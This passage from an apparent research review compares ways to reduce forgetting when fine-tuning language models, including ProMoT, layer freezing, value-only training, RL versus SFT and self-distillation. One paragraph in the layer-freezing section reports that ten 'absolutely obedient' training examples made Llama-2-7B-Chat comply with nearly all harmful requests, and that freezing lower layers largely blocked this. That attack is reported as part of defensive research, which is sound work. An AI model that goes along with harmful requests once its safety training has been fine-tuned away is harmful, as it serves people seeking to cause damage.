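| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 | 15.52 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 | 1.49 |
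| WikiLingua (summaries) | 4.59 | 0.00 | 4.84 | 1.14 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 17.52 | 15.43 | 20.10 | 18.87 |

Entailment training with ProMoT raised the average score above its original level, but nearly all of that gain came from CB, another entailment task. On the six tasks that need a different kind of answer, the average was 7.2, compared with 7.3 before training and 0.03 after standard fine-tuning. ProMoT therefore prevented the drop in scores without making the model better at these tasks overall. The two summarisation scores rose slightly, perhaps because entailment training had taught the model to keep to its source text.

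Training on French translation produced larger gains and larger losses. Translation into German improved greatly, and the score for translation into Romanian rose from 1.82 to 18.54, whereas standard fine-tuning on French had left the model almost unable to do either. But the summarisation scores fell by about three quarters, so the soft prompt did not absorb everything that harms other tasks.

The two stages have to be separate. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together on entailment, the model's TriviaQA score fell to 0.75 and its translation and summarisation scores all fell to zero. Attaching a fixed, random soft prompt during fine-tuning failed in the same way.

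A simpler option is to stop after the first stage. The model's weights never change, so removing the soft prompt restores the original model exactly. On RTE, the soft prompt alone scored 91.34%, close to ProMoT's 92.78%. Guessing between the two words would score only about 50%, so the soft prompt must have learned most of the task as well as the format. The second stage helped more on OpenBookQA, raising accuracy from 73.6% to 81.6%. Only the second stage can improve related tasks, such as German translation, once the soft prompt is removed.

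ProMoT also helped when the training data contained two formats. After standard fine-tuning on a mixture of entailment and French translation, the model scored 0.88 on German translation and 0.44 on XSum. With a separate soft prompt for each task, it scored 18.83 and 4.50. However, the largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and none had been instruction-tuned, so the results may not apply to the models that developers usually fine-tune now.

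### Freezing the lowest layers

Zheng and colleagues traced the sudden loss of old answers mostly to a model's lowest layers, so they keep these layers and the input embeddings fixed while the model learns a new task.

They support this with a bound for a simplified network of L linear layers. If the weights in each layer have size at most δ and change by at most ε, the final output moves by at most

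L ε (1 + δ)^{L−1} ‖X⁰‖,

where X⁰ is the input. Small changes add up from layer to layer, so fewer changing layers should mean a smaller total shift. The bound does not single out the lowest layers. For that, Zheng and colleagues rely on measurements of how each layer changed in training.

The table compares several methods on the invented biographies. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for the old task, and replay mixes old questions into the new data.

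| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Seven lowest layers frozen, early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing was the best method that required no old data. It still left more than half of the old questions unanswered, although the recovery experiments had shown that the model retained about 96% of the answers.

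The right number of layers to freeze depends on the task. After training on the ten "absolutely obedient" examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 99.8% of harmful requests. Freezing three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing six to 1.2%. This shows that freezing can block an unwanted change, but not that the model can learn something useful at the same time.

When the model had to learn new facts in ten rounds, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, while freezing one layer after the first round raised it to 70.9%. Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing more layers when the new data resemble what the model has already learned, and fewer when the format and facts are new, so a developer has to judge how new the task is before training starts.

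Replay has a similar difficulty, because a model's earlier training data is often secret. Ordinary web text is an easily available substitute, but Minder and colleagues' models learned new facts less well when it was mixed into the training data.

### Training only the value matrix

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, and the value matrix determines what information that token contributes. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* that fine-tuning only the value matrix should protect a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

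Their theory concerns a single layer of simplified, linear attention. Each task is to predict a number y from a list of d numbers, x, using

y = θ · x + noise,

where the vector θ differs from task to task. Pre-training covers many values of θ, so the model learns to work out θ from solved examples in the prompt. Without examples its best prediction is always zero. Fine-tuning then teaches it one particular task, θ₀, without examples.

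The table gives the error after subtracting the unavoidable noise. S is the error from always answering zero on the target task, and the opposite task is −θ₀.

| Training | Target task, no examples | Target task, unlimited examples | Opposite task, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | S | 0 | 0 |
| All weights | 0 | S | S |
| Value matrix only | 2S/(d + 4) | S/(d + 4)² | S/(d + 4)² |
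| Value matrix only, also on prompts with examples | 2S/(d + 4) | 0 | 4S/(d + 4)² |

When training can change all the weights, the best solution stores θ₀ in the value matrix and sets to zero the part of the query and key weights that compares the new input with the examples. Examples in the prompt then only hurt performance, and as their number grows, the model does no better than always answering zero, even on the task it was trained for.

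Freezing the query and key weights preserves the comparison. Given many examples of a task θ, the model then makes its prediction with the vector

wθ + θ₀/(d + 4),

where w is a scale in the value matrix. Training without examples does not determine w. If w = 1, the second term causes the same small error on every task.

Adding solved examples of the target task to the training prompts improves performance on that task but worsens it on others. The examples move w towards (d + 3)/(d + 4), and the two terms then add up to exactly θ₀ on the target task. On the opposite task, the vector is twice as far from the correct one as before, so the squared error is four times as large.

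Lee and colleagues tested these predictions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU. The table shows accuracy on humanities and on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), with and without seven solved examples in the test prompt.

| Weights trained | Humanities, no examples | STEM, no examples | Humanities, seven examples | STEM, seven examples |
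|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 66.7% |
| Key only | 66.4% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| Value only | 70.2% | 65.2% | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Value only, also on prompts with examples | 69.6% | 52.3% | 68.4% | 65.3% |

With seven examples in the prompt, STEM accuracy changed as the theory predicted. It fell by about 5 points when training changed all three matrices, hardly at all when training changed only the value matrix, and by 6.5 points when training also included examples. Those examples improved humanities accuracy by less than a point.

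Without examples in the prompt, training the value matrix alone lowered STEM accuracy more than training all three matrices did. The method therefore seems to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but not its knowledge of other subjects. Training the key matrix alone did not lower STEM accuracy, which the theory does not predict, though it also taught the model less about the humanities. The test had 1,000 questions across four subject groups, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

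Wang and colleagues also tried adding a solved example to every training prompt in ProMoT. After entailment training, this raised the average from 20.10 to 22.26, and the whole gain came from CB, the test task closest to the training task. But after French training, the largest gains were on trivia and summaries, so the trade-off that Lee and colleagues derive does not appear in every case.

### Staying close to the original model

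RL trains a model on its own answers, so it tends to change the model less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this is why RL causes less forgetting.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL and with SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts for both. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. RL hardly changed the scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered them, most sharply in mathematics.

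The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its original answers on the new task. They measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)],

where π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum runs over the possible answers y to a prompt x. They then averaged over the new task's prompts. The measure needs no data from old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model can do. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

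A stricter test used a small image classifier. Its task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the classifier is given a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "8", and a total of 0.2 to the odd digits. The nearest prediction that is always correct keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", giving them probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Labelling every even digit "0" would be just as correct but require a much larger change.

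SFT on arbitrary correct labels made the classifier forget more of a second task, recognising clothes, than RL did, but SFT on the nearest correct labels made it forget less. SFT on data generated by an RL-trained model matched RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers it trained on, and SFT could have the same advantage with suitable answers.

Ren and colleagues' compatible explanation is that solutions from other sources often contain tokens that conflict with the model's confident predictions, while its own answers rarely do. Skipping the most extreme of these tokens changed GSM8K accuracy by at most 2.6 points but did little to prevent the gradual loss of answer formats.

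### Penalties on drift

Developers can also discourage large changes directly by adding a penalty to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT + α × distance from the original model.

Lin and colleagues tried this in Sokoban. They measured the distance between the two models either by the KL divergence between their predictions or by the sum of squared changes in the weights (an L2 penalty). The table shows Llama's results with the strongest penalties (α = 0.5), alongside its results when trained with random names for the moves.

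| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no penalty | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT, KL penalty | 78% | 9% | 44% | 77% |
| SFT, L2 penalty | 77% | 48% | 62% | 67% |
| SFT, random names | 91% | 89% | 91% | 85% |

Both penalties made the model more responsive to the new names but worse at the original game. The decline was much larger in the card game, where Llama's success on ordinary hands fell from 71% to 10% with the KL penalty and to 15% with the L2 penalty.

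A penalty on moving away from the starting model discourages useful and harmful changes alike, so it discourages learning to play Sokoban as well as learning to ignore the names of the moves. Randomising the names during training discourages only the second, because a model that ignores them then plays worse.

### Mathematics under two objectives

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT and RL by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, they trained one version on solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote in its long "thinking" mode and another on solutions it wrote in its ordinary mode, keeping only the correct solutions. For RL, they used only the final answers, rewarding the model when its own attempts were correct.

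| Test | Before training | SFT, thinking mode | SFT, ordinary mode | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Average of four tests with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

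RL improved every score in the table. SFT improved the mathematics and science scores but lowered the rest. Output format may explain part of the decline. HaluEval answers are normally yes-or-no judgements, so a score of 2.3 probably means that the model seldom gave a usable answer.

Huan and colleagues also found that the models' internal activations shifted less after RL than after SFT. On the tests with little reasoning, however, the shift was 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT in thinking mode. A difference that small is unlikely to explain a 32-point gap in the average score.

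*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* used the same pre-trained model as Huan and colleagues, and solutions from the same larger model, but found that SFT improved coding and instruction following after an early dip. Huan and colleagues' SFT models may not have fully recovered from such a dip. The two studies also used different problems and training settings, so training length is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

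### Is the objective or the data at fault?

The usual SFT and RL objectives differ in two ways:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y | x)], with y from a fixed dataset,

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with y from the model itself.

A is high for good answers and low for bad ones. If A is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, RL amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated as the model learns. Shenfeld and colleagues tested an objective of this kind and found that it also kept the model close to its starting point, so learning from wrong answers is not essential to RL's benefit.

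Most direct comparisons of SFT and RL change the source of the answers along with the objective, as the table shows.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Task and compute | Objective and source of answers | RL did better under new rules |
| Huan and colleagues | Starting model and problems | Objective and source of answers | RL did better outside mathematics |
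| Shenfeld and colleagues, digits | SFT objective and images | Choice among correct labels | The nearest labels caused the least forgetting |
| Lin and colleagues, Sokoban | SFT objective and puzzles | Names of the moves | Varied names largely removed the failure |

The first two studies show that RL can work better than SFT, but they do not show that the SFT objective causes the failures. The last two kept SFT and changed the data, and the failures shrank or nearly disappeared. Hou and colleagues likewise found little difference between SFT and RL on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of attempts per problem. Together these results suggest that the failures come mostly from the data.

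RL is still useful. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the nearest correct labels only because their digit task was simple. For real tasks, RL is one of the few practical ways to find correct answers close to what the model would already write.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model kept its old abilities, whereas Lin and colleagues tested whether it followed new instructions in the task it had just learned. Training a model on its own answers helps it keep old abilities but does not guarantee that it will follow new instructions. In Sokoban, for example, Qwen trained with RL still did worse when the moves had new names.

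### Training on self-generated answers

Self-distillation aims to give SFT some of RL's advantage without a reward. In the original version, which *iSDFT* (2026) credits to Yang et al. (2024), the model rewrites the training answers once in its own words and is then trained on them with ordinary SFT. The rewritten answers differ less from what the model would have written, but they stay fixed while the model changes.

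Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model as its own teacher throughout training. The teacher has a worked demonstration in its prompt and guides the student, which does not. Models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with SFT and forgot much less. The method depends on in-context learning, so it should work best with models that already learn well from examples in the prompt.

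Another version gives the teacher feedback, such as error messages from a program. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), this version balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, the RL method that Huan and colleagues used. The paper also tested ordinary SFT on a fixed set of the teacher's successful answers. The model learned less about programming and forgot more, so training on answers from the model's own teacher is not enough by itself.

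In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking under continual training. The version with feedback forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed completely. They link this to a loop in which the student copies the teacher's flaws and passes them back to the teacher. In their view, self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable and its token-level guidance is reliable. Given the conflicting results, the method is promising but risky to use by default.

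### What the methods cost

The next table compares the methods' main drawbacks. The entries on computing are based on how each method works, because these studies did not measure all the methods on the same task.

| Method | Performance on the trained task | Computing compared with standard SFT | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMoT | Half a point lower to 4 points higher | An extra training stage | A way to tell which prompts use the trained format |
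| Frozen lower layers | Unchanged for biographies, 11 points lower in one test with new facts | Less | An idea of how new the task is |
| Value matrix only | About the same on humanities | Less | Access to the attention weights |
| Drift penalty | 14 to 61 points lower for Llama at the strongest setting | Somewhat more | The original model and a suitable penalty |
| Replay | Unchanged for biographies | More, as the data grow | Old data or a good substitute |
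| RL | As good or better in most comparisons | Much more | An automatic way to judge answers |
| Self-distillation during training | Better than SFT in one study | More | Demonstrations or feedback |

RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to write several answers to each problem during training. In the Sokoban and card-game experiments, Lin and colleagues set RL to run for 100 passes through the data, compared with 15 for SFT. They also had to start with a little SFT, since the untrained models rarely earned a reward.

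Only ProMoT requires a decision after training about whether to use the soft prompt for each task, and that decision can be difficult. For example, CB adds "Neither" to RTE's two answers, so the soft prompt might help the model with the question but make it less likely to choose the new answer. For the other methods, a developer still needs examples of unfamiliar tasks to decide how many layers to freeze or how strong a penalty to apply.
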